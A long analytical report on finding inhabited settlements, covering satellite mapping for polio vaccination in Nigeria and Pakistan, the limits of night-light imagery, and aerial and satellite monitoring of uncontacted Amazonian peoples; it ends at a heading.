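Polio vaccinators in northern Nigeria travelled to settlements that software and analysts had found on satellite images, whereas Colombia's census teams travelled to communities that local people had marked on maps. Some of the vaccination teams reported whether anyone lived in the settlements. Such reports are rare, and hand-drawn outlines of buildings don't show whether they are inhabited.

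Vaccination programmes need to know where people live because polio is easy to overlook. Fewer than one infection in a hundred causes paralysis, so the virus can circulate for years among children whom no health worker sees. To eradicate it, teams must give several doses to nearly every child under five, including those in hamlets of a few families. A faulty plan can leave out an inhabited settlement or send a team, sometimes with soldiers, to a village that everyone left long ago.

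### From hand-drawn maps to satellite maps

Polio cases in Nigeria rose from 21 in 2010 to 122 in 2012. This puzzled health officials because reported vaccination rates were above 90 percent, according to GRID3's *Outside the box* (2020). While driving through Gangara, a ward in Katsina State, some of them noticed that the villages they passed did not match the hand-drawn map at the ward headquarters. They visited 25 settlements from the map, recorded their names and positions, and laid these over Google Earth images. Many settlements were in the wrong place or had the wrong name, and some were missing. The officials then found faulty maps in all the northern areas with outbreaks.

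A campaign can report a high vaccination rate even if its plan omits a village. If a plan lists 900 children and the team vaccinates 855 of them, the reported rate is 95 percent. If the plan omits a village of 100 children, the true rate is 85.5 percent, but the team's figures don't show this. Barau, an official at Nigeria's primary health care agency, says in SciDev.Net's *Mapping techniques to leave no one behind* that most polio cases occurred in settlements that were missing from the plans or poorly monitored during campaigns.

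The agency and its partners began mapping eight northern states in December 2011. Barau, Zubairu and colleagues (2014), in *Improving polio vaccination coverage in Nigeria*, report that they produced maps for 2,238 wards, the smallest administrative areas. Ajiri, Okeibunor and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Poliovirus Outbreaks in the Lake Chad Sub-Region*, describe the procedure in most detail, because they followed it on the islands of Lake Chad:

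1. Analysts or software mark every settlement visible on recent sharp images. In Nigeria, software did most of this.
2. Field teams go to the settlements with local guides and record each name and position on a phone.
3. Staff lay the names over the images. They mark for another visit any name with no settlement beneath it and any settlement with no name.
4. Local leaders check the draft map, and planners assign each settlement to a vaccination team and a day.

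The third step makes these maps more reliable than the automatic ones because it can catch both overlooked hamlets and rocks that the software labeled as houses. Guides often had no name for a cluster of hamlets, so the map showed a code such as "HA-1" until somebody supplied a name.

The programme later covered ten states. *Supporting Polio eradication through the use of geographic information systems* (Vouillamoz, 2018) counted over 11,000 built-up areas, 24,000 villages and 60,000 hamlet areas in the programme's database. Hamlet areas, which group hamlets (settlements of fewer than 20 homes) that lie within 200 metres of one another, made up more than 60 percent of the entries.

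### How many settlements the plans had left out

GRID3 reports that the new maps included settlements of up to 1,000 people that earlier maps had omitted and vaccinators had not visited for many years. It gives no total, but a field census conducted without satellite images does.

*Polio Field Census and Vaccination of Underserved Populations* (Gidado, Nguku and colleagues, 2013) describes searches for remote settlements in 17 Nigerian states between August 2012 and April 2013. Teams compared the health offices' lists of settlements with lists from community leaders, then went out with guides and looked for more settlements on the way. They recorded 40,212, including those of nomadic herders. Vaccination campaigns had never visited about 4,600 of them, or 11.5 percent, and the most recent campaign had missed 19 percent.

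The settlements that no campaign had visited held 89,609 children under five, about 19 per settlement. Across all the settlements, 53,738 children had never received polio vaccine. Even if all of them lived in never-visited settlements, the other 35,871 children there, or 40 percent, must have received vaccine elsewhere. Health workers had evidently met many of these families without knowing where they lived.

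The census shows how many settlements campaigns had missed, but not how many of those the satellite maps found. Gidado and colleagues acknowledge that their teams may also have missed isolated settlements, and say that planners were considering satellite images for this reason. *Revelation of an important weakness in polio elimination efforts in Nigeria*, a survey of two districts in 2013, also found many nomadic settlements that no campaign had visited. It attributed this to poor planning, too little money for transport and the failure to involve community leaders, problems that better images can only partly solve.

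### Places on the plan that nobody reached

Once every settlement was on a map, supervisors could check whether teams had visited each one. Vaccinators carried phones that recorded their position every two minutes, and staff copied the tracks to a laptop each evening. *Tracking Vaccination Teams During Polio Campaigns in Northern Nigeria* (Touray, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) explains how the system calculated coverage from these tracks. The system divided towns into 50-metre squares and drew a circle with a radius of 75 metres around each village and 50 metres around each hamlet. A square or circle counted as visited if it contained at least one valid point.

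These rules allowed some errors. A car driving past a hamlet at 5 metres a second would cross the circle in 20 seconds, so it would have a one in six chance of leaving a point there. That point would count as a visit, because the speed limit for valid points did not apply to hamlets. The system also listed a hamlet area as missed only if teams had visited fewer than 40 percent of its hamlets. An area where they had visited two out of five was listed as "partially covered", although nobody had been to the other three.

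Tracking showed that teams had not visited many of the places on the map. In Kano State, the number of "chronically missed" settlements, those missed in three campaigns in a row, fell from 1,298 in 2014 to 165 in 2015. Supervisors had meanwhile received tablets, which staff called the "Hamlet Buster", loaded with satellite images and settlement positions to guide teams to these places. Vouillamoz credits the tablets with first doses for hundreds of children.

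In two other states the number of missed settlements rose, from 1,239 to 3,799 in Zamfara and from 1,567 to 2,358 in Bauchi. Touray and colleagues attribute this mainly to insecurity. The programme also tracked more districts per campaign, 80 in 2015 compared with 60 in 2014, which may have contributed. The missed settlements were already on the map, and the difficulty was reaching them.

Even a correct track shows only that a vaccinator entered a settlement. Parents may have refused the vaccine, or the children may have been out.

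### Polio in insurgent-held Borno

The World Health Organization took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries in 2015, after more than a year without a case. By then the jihadist group Boko Haram controlled much of the north-eastern state of Borno, and health workers could not enter 50 to 60 percent of the state's settlements. Phone masts and clinics had shut down or been destroyed. People who fled could seldom say what had happened in neighbouring villages.

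According to Forbi, Musa and colleagues (2023), in *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*, many people in the programme believed that the population remaining in insurgent-held areas was too small and scattered to sustain the virus. Then, in August and September 2016, health workers found polio in four children who had come out of those areas. The virus was most closely related to one detected in Borno in 2011, so this line had spread undetected for about five years, which required a steady supply of unvaccinated children. The cases were therefore good evidence that many people still lived there, found before anyone had searched for them systematically on satellite images.

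*Finding inhabited settlements and tracking vaccination progress* (Higgins, Adamu and colleagues, 2019) describes the search that followed, which began in September 2016 with Marte, a district where every settlement was out of reach. The team compared current images with some from earlier that year and from before the conflict, so at least some of the images that could have corrected the programme's belief existed before the search began. *Conducting public health surveillance in areas of armed conflict* (Wiesen, Dankoli and colleagues, 2022) confirms that until the search, staff had conflicting information about how many people remained and where.

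### Telling inhabited villages from abandoned ones

The analysts used images with pixels of 31 to 50 centimetres, which are too coarse to show people clearly, so they used grass to judge whether a village was inhabited. Borno is mostly dry, but rain between June and August quickly covers bare ground with thick grass. Where people live, walking keeps the paths and courtyards clear. In an abandoned village, grass has covered both by the end of the rains, even if the houses look sound.

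The analysts classed a settlement as inhabited if its paths and courtyards were clear, abandoned if all of them were overgrown, and partially abandoned if only some were. One clear road through the middle was not enough to show that people lived there, since travellers could have kept it open. The analysts also estimated what share of the buildings still stood. When fire destroys the roof of a house, the inner walls often remain visible from above.

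By December 2017 they had assessed all 11,927 mapped settlements in the 22 districts with inaccessible areas:

- inhabited: 8,062
- partially abandoned: 662
- abandoned, with some buildings standing: 1,311
- abandoned and completely destroyed: 1,892

An ordinary building map could not have separated the 1,311 abandoned settlements that still had buildings from the inhabited ones.

The team estimated the population from figures made before most people fled. They set the figures for abandoned settlements to zero and multiplied the rest by the share of buildings still standing. A village that once had 200 young children and had lost half its houses would count as having 100 if its paths were clear and none if they were overgrown. If half of the remaining village was overgrown, it would still count as having 100, which is probably too many. The figure would be too low if families had crowded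 into the surviving houses.

By this method, Borno had about 1.11 million children under five at the end of 2016, and 337,411 of them lived in settlements that no tracked team had reached since the outbreak began. If a fifth of the population was under five, those settlements held about 1.7 million people of all ages. A year later the number of unreached children had fallen to 157,256. Higgins and colleagues attribute 70 percent of the fall to vaccinators reaching new areas and the rest to families fleeing to places where teams could work. They had to assume that everyone from an abandoned village had fled to such a place rather than to another village under Boko Haram control.

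Other published figures for Borno differ. Forbi and colleagues reported that 468,800 children were trapped in inaccessible areas in December 2016. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, a report on Nigeria by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimates that 130,000 to 210,000 of these children were still unreached in October 2017. The later figure from Higgins and colleagues is within that range, but this is only weak confirmation because both estimates came from satellite images and probably from the same project.

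### What the teams found when they arrived

Between May and September 2017, security personnel escorting vaccinators recorded whether the settlements they entered had inhabitants. Higgins and colleagues compared 1,631 of these reports with the analysts' judgements.

| Judgement from the images | People found | Nobody found |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabited or partially abandoned | 1,064 | 186 |
| Abandoned | 70 | 311 |

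The analysts had correctly judged 1,064 of the 1,134 settlements where the escorts found people to be inhabited, a recall of 94 percent. Precision was 85 percent. The visited settlements were not a random sample, but the analysts had judged 23 percent of them abandoned, close to the 27 percent in the whole area. Applying the error rates in the table to all 11,927 settlements gives a recall of 93 percent, so the mix of places visited made little difference.

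This is an impressive result for a method based on grass, but it means that nearly one in five of the settlements that looked abandoned were inhabited. The analysts missed 6 percent of inhabited settlements, about ten times the acceptable share of missed survivors in the pandemic scenario. The share of people missed would be smaller if the misjudged settlements were small.

Some of the 70 misses and 186 false finds were probably correct when the satellite took the picture. If people leave in the dry season, no new grass grows until the rains, so their village can look inhabited for months. If they return in the dry season, new paths don't show until they have trampled the old grass. A searcher could reduce such errors by looking again after the next rains. The escorts' reports may also contain errors, because people who saw armed men approaching had good reason to hide, and if they did, their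 village would be recorded as empty.

The table also leaves out any settlement that was not already on the map. The analysts examined places that the programme had mapped between 2012 and 2015, so a camp set up in the bush since then would not appear in either row. The 94 percent figure measures how well they judged known settlements, and overall recall must have been lower if there were any new ones.

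Even with these errors, the images prevented many dangerous journeys. In the first round of visits with soldiers, planners chose settlements without the assessments, and 64 percent of the places visited were empty. In the second round, they began to prioritize settlements that looked inhabited, and the share fell to 32 percent. At those rates, reaching 100 inhabited settlements would take about 278 visits without the images and 147 with them.

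One trained person or a small team could assess about 1,000 settlements in a week if the images were available. Four analysts took several months to cover Borno because they had to wait for new images. At the time of publication, Higgins and colleagues were training a neural network on their own judgements to speed up the assessments, but this would not have shortened the wait for images.

Later visits provide a rough check on the estimated number of children. From late 2017 to mid-2020, teams with military escorts vaccinated 123,561 children in 4,941 inaccessible communities, according to Forbi and colleagues, and about 30,000 in the state remained unreached in 2020. Together these make nearly 154,000, close to the estimate of 157,256 for December 2017. The match is partly luck, since children were born, grew too old for the vaccine and escaped in the meantime, and some communities may have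 had earlier visits. Still, it suggests that the estimate was not wildly wrong.

The programme also recruited local people with phones to look for paralysed children. These informants worked in 5,691 inaccessible settlements, including 1,010 that previously had no polio surveillance. They could ask who lived in a house and whether a child was ill, which images cannot show.

Africa was certified free of wild polio in August 2020, but GRID3, which grew out of the Nigerian mapping, still updates the settlement maps. Its chief executive, Levy, reports in *Notes from the CEO* (2026) that a new edition for Nigeria marks neighbourhoods within settlements. Levy gives no results from field checks of this edition, so the Borno visits of 2017 remain the better evidence. The original maps required supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, while the current ones use free building footprints from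 large technology companies. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers had been told that places along the Lokoro River were uninhabited, but GRID3 reports that its data showed settlements there.

### Pakistan

Pakistan and Afghanistan are the only countries where wild polio has never stopped spreading (Mbaeyi, Kishore and colleagues, *Eradicating polio in Pakistan and other countries in the Eastern Mediterranean region*, 2026). Pakistan had 74 cases in 2024 and 31 in 2025. It had eight in 2026 before the campaign scheduled for early November, according to Arab News' *Pakistan launches polio vaccination drive to reach around 24 million children* (2026).

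The published evidence on satellite mapping in Pakistan is thin. None of the sources below compares settlements found on images with what teams found on the ground, or counts the settlements that earlier plans had missed. The programme may hold such data.

Pakistan's polio campaign was recently still using low-quality maps, drawn by local teams, that did not show hard-to-reach areas, according to Awan's *Polio Eradication in Pakistan* (2025). Awan, who works for the health department of Punjab province, proposes copying Nigeria's satellite maps and vaccinator tracking but does not test either. The paper's claim that nobody had tried to digitalise the programme is overstated. In 2016 the programme signed an agreement with the national mapping agency for modern maps, according to The Express Tribune's *Survey of Pakistan to help improve polio campaigns* (2016). A document by the Pakistan Polio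 Eradication Initiative (2022) also lists a "Geographic Coverage Support System" among its terms. Neither source shows how many settlements these efforts added.

Pakistan does publish how many children its campaigns miss. The news agency IANS, in *Pakistan* (2026), reports that the first campaign of 2026 vaccinated 44.3 million children and missed 0.95 million:

- 670,000 were not at home
- 233,000 were out of reach because of insecurity, community boycotts or snow
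- 53,000 had parents who refused

These groups account for all the children reported as missed. None of them would include a child in a settlement that was not on the plan, so the campaign's reported coverage of 98 percent does not rule out the problem that officials found in Gangara.

There is little sign, however, that unknown settlements sustain polio transmission in Pakistan. The CDC's *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* for Pakistan (Mbaeyi, ul Haq and colleagues, 2024) reports that widespread transmission had returned to Karachi, Peshawar and Quetta. Sewage samples revealed the virus in these large, well-known cities. A map of buildings would help a team divide up the streets, but it would not help them vaccinate children who are away from home or persuade parents to accept the vaccine.

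Mobile families are harder to plan for, because a correct map of houses does not show where a family is staying in a given week. *Movement patterns of high risk mobile populations in Pakistan and Afghanistan* describes censuses in 2017 and 2018 that recorded young children from mobile groups living in settlements in 43 Pakistani districts. In the campaign IANS describes, teams vaccinated 2.5 million "guest" children, who were staying away from home. Many of the 670,000 absent children may have been among them, so an empty house does not always mean that the map is wrong or that a child was missed.

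*Mapathons versus automated feature extraction* (Mendes, Palmer and colleagues, 2021) tested building detection for vaccination plans in two rugged, dry "Central Asian" districts that vaccinators could not enter. The districts' location is secret, so the study cannot count as evidence about Pakistan. It compared volunteers with software from the mapping company Ecopia, using the same sharp images of 6,146 km² for both. The volunteers marked 92,713 structures and the software marked 53,150, partly because the software drew a walled compound as one shape while volunteers marked each building inside it.

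The researchers therefore left compounds out when they matched the two sets. Of the volunteers' finds, 28 percent had a match within five metres, as did 30 percent of the software's. Two experts then checked 100 unmatched finds from each set against the images and judged 84.5 percent of the volunteers' and 90.5 percent of the software's to be real. On these figures, each method found only about a third of the real structures that the other found, although inaccurate positions may explain some of the mismatch. Using both methods would therefore find many more structures than using either alone.

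Mendes and colleagues estimated the population by assuming that every compound held three families of seven, or 21 people. Nobody could visit to check, and the volunteers did not record whether a building was in use. In Borno, the same assumption would have counted people in every abandoned village whose walls were still standing.

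## What night lights show and miss

The building maps that Mendes and colleagues tested could not show whether anyone used a house. A lamp burning at night is better evidence that someone does, because somebody usually has to fuel it, pay for it or repair it. Satellites have recorded such lights over nearly the whole Earth every night for decades, but searching for light in otherwise dark country would miss the more than a billion people who live in places that look as dark from orbit as uninhabited land.

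### Two generations of sensors

The US Air Force designed its Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) to show forecasters clouds by moonlight. The camera had to amplify very faint light, so it also recorded lamps and fires on the ground. The camera's successor is the day-night band of VIIRS, an instrument on a satellite launched in 2011 for NASA and the US weather agency NOAA.

Both sensors measure radiance, the light that a patch of ground sends towards the satellite. The unit is nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian (a steradian is a unit of solid angle), usually shortened to nW. The table draws on *VIIRS night-time lights* (Elvidge, Baugh and colleagues, 2017), *How Data-Poor Countries Remain Data Poor* (Andersson, Hall and Archila, 2019) and *Lighting the Way* (Energy for Growth Hub, 2021).

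| | DMSP | VIIRS |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the data | 1992 to 2013 | 2012 to the present |
| Ground covered by one reading | About 25 km² | 0.55 km² (742 m across) |
| Local time of the pass | 8 to 10 pm | About 1:30 am |
| Levels of brightness | 64 | 16,384 |
| Faintest light, nominally | 0.5 nW | 0.2 nW |

VIIRS is the better camera, but it passes when most people are asleep and many towns have dimmed their lamps. DMSP passed while people were still up, but it often misplaced their lights, by up to 3 kilometres, and light from bright places spilled into neighbouring pixels (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025, *Illuminating the Global South*). Correcting for the spill raised the share of the world's pixels that showed no light in 2012 from 88 to 91 percent.

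### What a few lamps add to one pixel

A VIIRS pixel covers 5.5 billion square centimetres, so raising its radiance by 1 nW/cm²/sr takes 5.5 watts per steradian in the satellite's direction. Suppose an outdoor LED bulb casts 2 watts of light on the ground, at wavelengths the sensor records, and the ground reflects a fifth of it. The reflected 0.4 watts spread over the whole sky, so 0.4 / π = 0.13 watts per steradian goes straight up. The bulb therefore adds 0.023 nW/cm²/sr to the pixel's radiance.

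The faintest light the sensor can detect varies with the place and the moon. NASA tested 30 large regions and found that the faintest detectable radiance was 0.3 to 0.8 nW on nights with less than half a moon. Annual maps need more light. Elvidge and colleagues found very few lit cells below 1 nW in their 2015 map, which they think probably reflects the sensor's limit.

| Source, outdoors | Adds to the pixel | Number needed for 0.3 nW | Number needed for 1 nW |
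|---|---|---|---|
| LED bulb (2 W of light) | 0.023 nW | 13 | 43 |
| Cooking fire (3 W of light in all directions) | 0.043 nW | 7 | 23 |
| Street lamp (25 W of light) | 0.29 nW | 1 | 4 |

The wattages are rough assumptions, but the results fit what researchers have observed. NASA says VIIRS can detect an isolated highway lamp. McCallum, Kyba and colleagues (2022) report in *Estimating global economic well-being with unlit settlements* that 12 street lamps built in a dark field for a test were clearly visible.

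A hamlet is much dimmer. Forty families with one bulb each would fall just short of 1 nW even if every bulb hung outside, and a bulb under a roof adds almost nothing. Seven cooking fires could reach the lower limit, but few people are cooking when the satellite passes over at 1:30 am.

Trees dim the light further. NASA corrects for trees in towns with a formula in which the share of light passing straight up through randomly scattered leaves is e<sup>−0.5 × L</sup>. L is the number of square metres of leaf above each square metre of ground. If L is 5, which is plausible for rainforest, 8 percent of the light gets through, and reaching 0.3 nW would take about 160 bulbs instead of 13.

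### Moonlight, fires and stray light

Moonlight reflected from the ground can be brighter than a village. When the moon was at least half full, NASA's detection limit rose to between 1.8 and 4.6 nW. Software that estimates and subtracts the moonlight brought it back below 0.5 nW. Elvidge and colleagues instead discard moonlit readings, along with those spoiled by stray light, which occurs when the sun shines on the satellite while the ground below is dark. According to NASA, stray light affects up to a quarter of night scenes at middle and high latitudes. In the far north, summer nights are too bright to use, so the annual map depends on the rest of the year.

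Burning fields and forests are harder to remove because they are real lights on the ground. To filter them out, Elvidge and colleagues take all of a cell's readings for the year and discard the highest and lowest, one at a time, until the spread of the remaining values settles. This removes fires, which burn for a few nights, but keeps towns, which are lit on most nights. It would also remove the lights of a camp that people used for three weeks.

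The team checked whether this filter had deleted inhabited places by comparing its results for Australia with LandScan, one of the population maps in the dam study. The deleted cells contained very few people. This is good evidence that the filter keeps towns, but LandScan would also miss a temporary camp.

Gas flares remain on the annual map. The brightest spot on Earth in 2015 was a flare in Venezuela, at about 98,000 nW, compared with 2,800 nW for the brightest part of Las Vegas. A flare means that someone built an oil field, but its brightness doesn't show how many people live nearby.

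### How much of the inhabited world is dark

McCallum and colleagues laid the 2015 VIIRS night-lights map over the World Settlement Footprint for the same year and found that 19 percent of the world's settlement area was in pixels with no detectable artificial light.

Their abstract seems to say that Africa holds 39 percent of the world's unlit settlement area, or 65 percent of the rural part. It can't mean that, because the paper gives 40 percent for rural Asia, and 65 and 40 add up to more than 100. The figures make sense as shares of each continent's own settlement area:

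- Africa: 39 percent unlit, or 65 percent in rural areas
- Asia: 23 percent unlit, or 40 percent in rural areas
- Europe: 16 percent unlit

A press report, *Satellites chart unlit territory and poverty hotspots* (2022), described the 19 percent as one in five settlements, but the figure is a share of settlement area. Unlit settlements tend to be small, so the share of settlements without light must be higher.

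The 19 percent estimate has errors in both directions. It is too high in some places because people had switched off their lamps before the satellite passed at 1:30 am. McCallum and colleagues think this partly explains the European figure, along with scattered farmhouses and councils that dim street lamps to save money. Other errors make the estimate too low. One bright petrol station makes a whole pixel count as lit, including any dark houses in it. The settlement map also missed many thatched houses, huts and tents, so the estimate leaves them out, although most probably had no electric light.

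A newer study counts people instead of area. According to the Center for Political Studies' *New study finds more than one billion people worldwide live in energy poverty* (2024), Brian Min and colleagues used almost 3,000 nights of VIIRS data for 115 developing countries. They found 1.18 billion people, 657 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, living in settlements whose light was statistically indistinguishable from that of similar uninhabited land. Official figures put the number without electricity at 733 million. Many of the rest of the 1.18 billion presumably have a connection that they seldom use or cannot afford.

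The data end in 2020, but HREA, the project that publishes them, announced in January 2026 that it was extending the series through 2025. Electrification may have reduced the number since 2020, but ICTworks' *1 billion people live in electricity energy poverty*, a synopsis of the study, says population growth had outpaced earlier progress.

### Checks against records on the ground

Andersson, Hall and Archila looked for 147 communities in Burkina Faso whose positions they had confirmed on daytime images. The smallest had about 7,400 inhabitants. They used a generous rule, counting a community as detected if any pixel in a block of nine around its centre was lit.

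DMSP never detected 83 of the communities, or 57 percent, in 21 years. Those 83 communities had 934,000 inhabitants in total, and the largest had 32,207. For 2012, when both sensors were working, DMSP detected 59 communities and VIIRS detected 66. Combined, they detected 69, or 47 percent. The VIIRS map used only 13 nights of data, so a full year might have revealed more communities. But the map had not been filtered for fires, so some of the 66 detections may have been burning fields.

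The researchers suspect that the main cause was a lack of electric light. In 2006 census data, only about 1 percent of households in the communities they could check had electricity. But their paper is inconsistent about whether the better-connected communities were easier to detect, so the main cause remains uncertain. A searcher relying on night lights would have missed more than half of these towns, all of them far larger than a hamlet.

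Other tests measure how accurately the lights show which places have electricity. *PowerScour* (Correa, Shah and colleagues, 2022) compared VIIRS data with the positions of more than 57,000 transformers in Kenya, and its program classified 73.4 percent of places correctly. The paper also cites results for gridlight, a commercial program, which had a balanced accuracy of 82 percent in Nassarawa and 72 percent in Ondo, both in Nigeria, and 61 percent in Mozambique. Balanced accuracy averages the scores for places with and without electricity, so guessing would give 50 percent.

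*Reliable Detection of Unelectrified Communities using Night Light Satellite Imagery* used records of about 1.6 million electricity connections in Uganda. Areas with radiance below a threshold were unconnected about 95 percent of the time. Areas above it were connected more than 80 percent of the time only where there were over 200 households per square kilometre, and the results were poor where houses were sparse. A slightly raised reading in remote country may therefore come from noise or fire, or from a village with its own generator or solar lamps.

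The evidence from Asia is mainly about living standards. Chiovelli and colleagues compared lights with surveys of thousands of Indonesian villages and of villages and towns across India. Brighter places were generally better off, but the match was far from perfect. The study does not show what share of inhabited villages the sensor detects.

### Averaging over many nights

A village too dim to detect on one night may become detectable when software averages readings from hundreds of nights. Suppose the village adds 0.05 nW to each reading and random noise shifts each reading by about 0.3 nW. The noise in an average of *n* independent nights is 0.3 / √*n*, so after 400 nights it is 0.015 nW, less than a third of the village's signal.

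Averaging does not remove errors that recur every night. Pale sand, for instance, always reflects more moonlight than forest. The method that Min and O'Keeffe (2020) describe deals with this in four steps:

1. It samples cells with no settlement in or beside them, up to 500 for each of 17 types of land.
2. A statistical model learns how bright such cells are for a given date, hour, moon and type of land.
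3. For each settlement and night, software subtracts the brightness the model expects and divides the remainder by the normal variation.
4. It averages the results for the year and converts them to a score from 0 to 1.

The village in the example would be 0.17 units brighter than expected on an average night and would score about 0.13. That score is low, but over 400 nights it is clearly higher than random noise alone would produce. Correa and colleagues also found that nightly data helped with dim and irregular lighting. According to an excerpt from Min's later study, Sun-Connect's *Lost in the dark*, the team checked its classifications against ground surveys at several scales.

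Averaging many nights of data can therefore recover dim villages, provided that they emit some light at 1:30 am. The team used almost 3,000 nights and still detected no light from the settlements where 1.18 billion people live.

### Places that are on no map

All of these methods start from a map of where people live, so they can show that a known village has light, but they do not find unmapped ones. Min and O'Keeffe score only the cells that Facebook's settlement layer marks as inhabited. Correa and colleagues use WorldPop to exclude uninhabited areas, and the Ugandan study takes household locations from Google's building data.

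Min and O'Keeffe's method could even discard the evidence a searcher wants. If the settlement layer omits a village, the software treats the village's cell as empty land. If that cell is in the background sample and is unusually bright, the software removes it as an outlier, on the reasonable assumption that such brightness is not background noise.

A searcher could reverse this by scoring every cell and keeping the bright ones where the map shows nobody. There is some evidence that this would work. Andersson, Hall and Archila noticed clusters of light in Burkina Faso that matched no community on their list. Some may have been among the 53 places they had excluded because they had no coordinates, and others may never have been on the list.

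Searching night-light images for faint lights would produce many false alarms. The Earth's land fills about 270 million VIIRS pixels. If the noise followed a normal distribution and the searcher kept every pixel more than three standard deviations above the expected value, chance alone would produce about 370,000 false detections. Fires and flares would add more. Sharp daytime images could eliminate most of them, so night lights might serve as a first stage of a search, like the coarse images that reveal clearings, although they would still miss every village without lamps.

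### What darkness proves

The more often inhabited places are dark, the less a dark pixel lowers the chance that people live there. The table uses the 65 percent figure for rural Africa and assumes that one empty pixel in 1,000 looks lit.

| Chance of people before looking | If the pixel is dark | If the pixel is lit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.65% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 0.0065% | 3.4% |

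Darkness in a night-light image lowers the chance that people live in a place by only about a third. It would hardly lower the chance that people without electric lamps live there. Darkness is more informative in a country where nearly every house has bright outdoor lights, but even there it cannot rule out a farmhouse or a camp. Night lights can still help measure remoteness, and researchers in Amazonia have used distance to the nearest one as an input to a village classifier.

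A lit pixel raises the odds 350-fold, so it is strong evidence in most places. In almost uninhabited country, however, a single lit pixel is still more likely than not to be a false alarm, as the last row shows. Light that returns to the same spot for weeks is much stronger evidence, because lightning and most fires don't recur in one place for that long.

After a pandemic that shut down the power grids, most towns that are lit today would go dark, and a generator running in one of them would stand out much more than it does now. Solar street lamps with automatic switches could mislead a searcher, though, because they could keep shining over empty roads for years.

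## Uncontacted peoples of Amazonia seen from aircraft and satellites

Most uncontacted peoples, the Indigenous groups that avoid sustained contact with outsiders, live in the forests of Amazonia. They have no electric lights for satellites to detect, and the makers of building maps trained their software on very few huts like theirs. Officials and anthropologists have still watched some of these groups from aircraft since the late 1990s, and more recently by satellite. Their results are closer than any map benchmark to a test of whether remoteness hides people. These results probably understate what a determined searcher could find, because Brazilian officials avoid approaching the people they monitor.

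### How many groups there are

Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples, Funai, holds 114 records of isolated groups. It has confirmed 29 of them, is studying 25 and is still assessing initial information about the other 60, according to Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados*. In May, Brasil 247 (2026) also reported 114 records and 29 confirmed groups.

*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the campaign group Survival International, gives a count of at least 196 peoples and groups in ten countries, 95 percent of them in the Amazon and 124 of them in Brazil. To add a group that was not already widely known, Survival required well-tested direct accounts from at least two sources, or evidence that the government had verified.

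The total depends partly on how each country counts. Brazil counts every group separately, so its isolated Yanomami make up eight entries. Other countries count each people once, so the Mashco Piro of Peru are a single entry, although they live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Survival follows each country's practice and says that counting every group separately would give a total above 196.

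Nobody has counted the people in these groups. One team in the forecasting tournament mentioned ten thousand people, which would average about 50 per group across 196 groups.

### Why so many reports stay unconfirmed

A record may begin with townspeople who saw strangers once or twice. To confirm it, Funai has to show that a group lives there, but its policy since 1987 has been not to seek contact. Staff therefore look for trails, abandoned houses and other traces, which are scarce where a few dozen people move through a large forest. Brasil de Fato quotes Coiab and Opi, two organisations that defend isolated peoples, as saying that Funai had confirmed only five of more than 80 records under investigation since 2010.

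The agency is also short of staff. Marco Aurélio Milken Costa, who runs its work on isolated peoples, admits in O Povo's *Brasil lidera número de povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção* (2025) that it cannot work on every record that needs attention. Funai's *Relatório de Gestão Integrado 2025* (2026) sets a target of reducing the "unqualified" records from 86 to 82. Funai had confirmed 28 groups by March 2025, according to Agência Brasil (2025), so the 86 are evidently the rest of the 114 records. Funai reports 30 assessments of records during 2025, but the number of confirmed groups was only 29 in May 2026, so few of the assessments can have ended in confirmation.

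Confirmation is also politically difficult, because it strengthens the case for closing land to loggers, miners and ranchers. Fábio Ribeiro, Opi's coordinator and a former Funai employee, told O Povo that groups receive protection only once Funai has produced enough proof. Costa replied that many unconfirmed records already lie inside protected areas. In the Ituna-Itatá territory, a Funai team found traces including a water container, which neighbouring Asurini people identified. Funai then moved one of the officials who had signed the team's report to its human resources department, and he told reporters that this was retaliation, according to Brasil de Fato.

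The backlog is therefore poor evidence that satellites cannot find people. Some of the 85 unconfirmed groups may have moved or died out, and others may never have existed. With more staff and less political opposition, Funai could have settled many of these cases sooner using the same instruments.

### What aircraft have found

On low flights, Funai's staff estimate how many people live in a village and compare its houses and gardens with those of known peoples. *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (Walker, Hamilton and Groth, 2014) used the results of such flights, which began as early as 1998 in the study region and had confirmed five gardening communities there. Some of the people fled from the aircraft, and others shot arrows at it. Mongabay describes photographs, released by Brazil in 2008, in which people in red body paint aim their bows at the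 plane.

These reactions make counting difficult. In 2011, a crew flying over one small village recorded at least nine people. Members of the group made contact with outsiders three years later, when published estimates put its size at about 40 to 60. If the group was that large in 2011, the crew saw 15 to 23 percent of it. The others may have been hiding, indoors, under trees or away hunting.

Walker and Hamilton (2019), in *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, advise against flights altogether. They argue that flights are harmful and unreliable because they frighten people, and that measuring houses and gardens on satellite images gives better population estimates. In 2014, an hour of flying cost about $1,500, enough to buy sharp satellite images of 150 km².

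Flights are better than satellite images at establishing whether a clearing is a village. One flight showed that more than 30 clearings visible on satellite images of a Peruvian national park were all natural. Another produced photographs of a gardening village that Walker and colleagues could not find on their satellite images. It did not match the village they had located nearby.

### What expeditions learn on foot

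Funai's staff get their most detailed evidence on the ground. Superinteressante's *Arqueologia do presente* describes how Daniel Cangussu has followed the traces of the Hi-Merimã people for years without meeting them. A reinforced bridge, or the mark of a walking stick beside footprints, suggests that the group includes an older person. An unusually strong hammock stake can indicate a pregnant woman, and tiny stakes found later suggest that she has had her baby. A badly made basket may be the work of a child who is still learning.

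The expeditions look for traces and turn back if they hear voices. The whole team is tested for contagious diseases beforehand. These precautions protect the people being studied but slow the work, and a team needs some idea of where to look. The people may also hide their traces. Salomon Dunu, a Matsés man from Peru, told Survival that his uncontacted neighbours cover their tracks with leaves and sticks when they hear someone coming.

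Funai confirmed the existence of the Kawahiva in 1999, and its field coordinator, Jair Candor, first filmed a group of them in 2011 as they walked through the forest, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos*. A child who saw his team shouted the group's word for "enemy". Candor's images established beyond doubt that the Kawahiva existed.

### Estimating population from gardens and roofs

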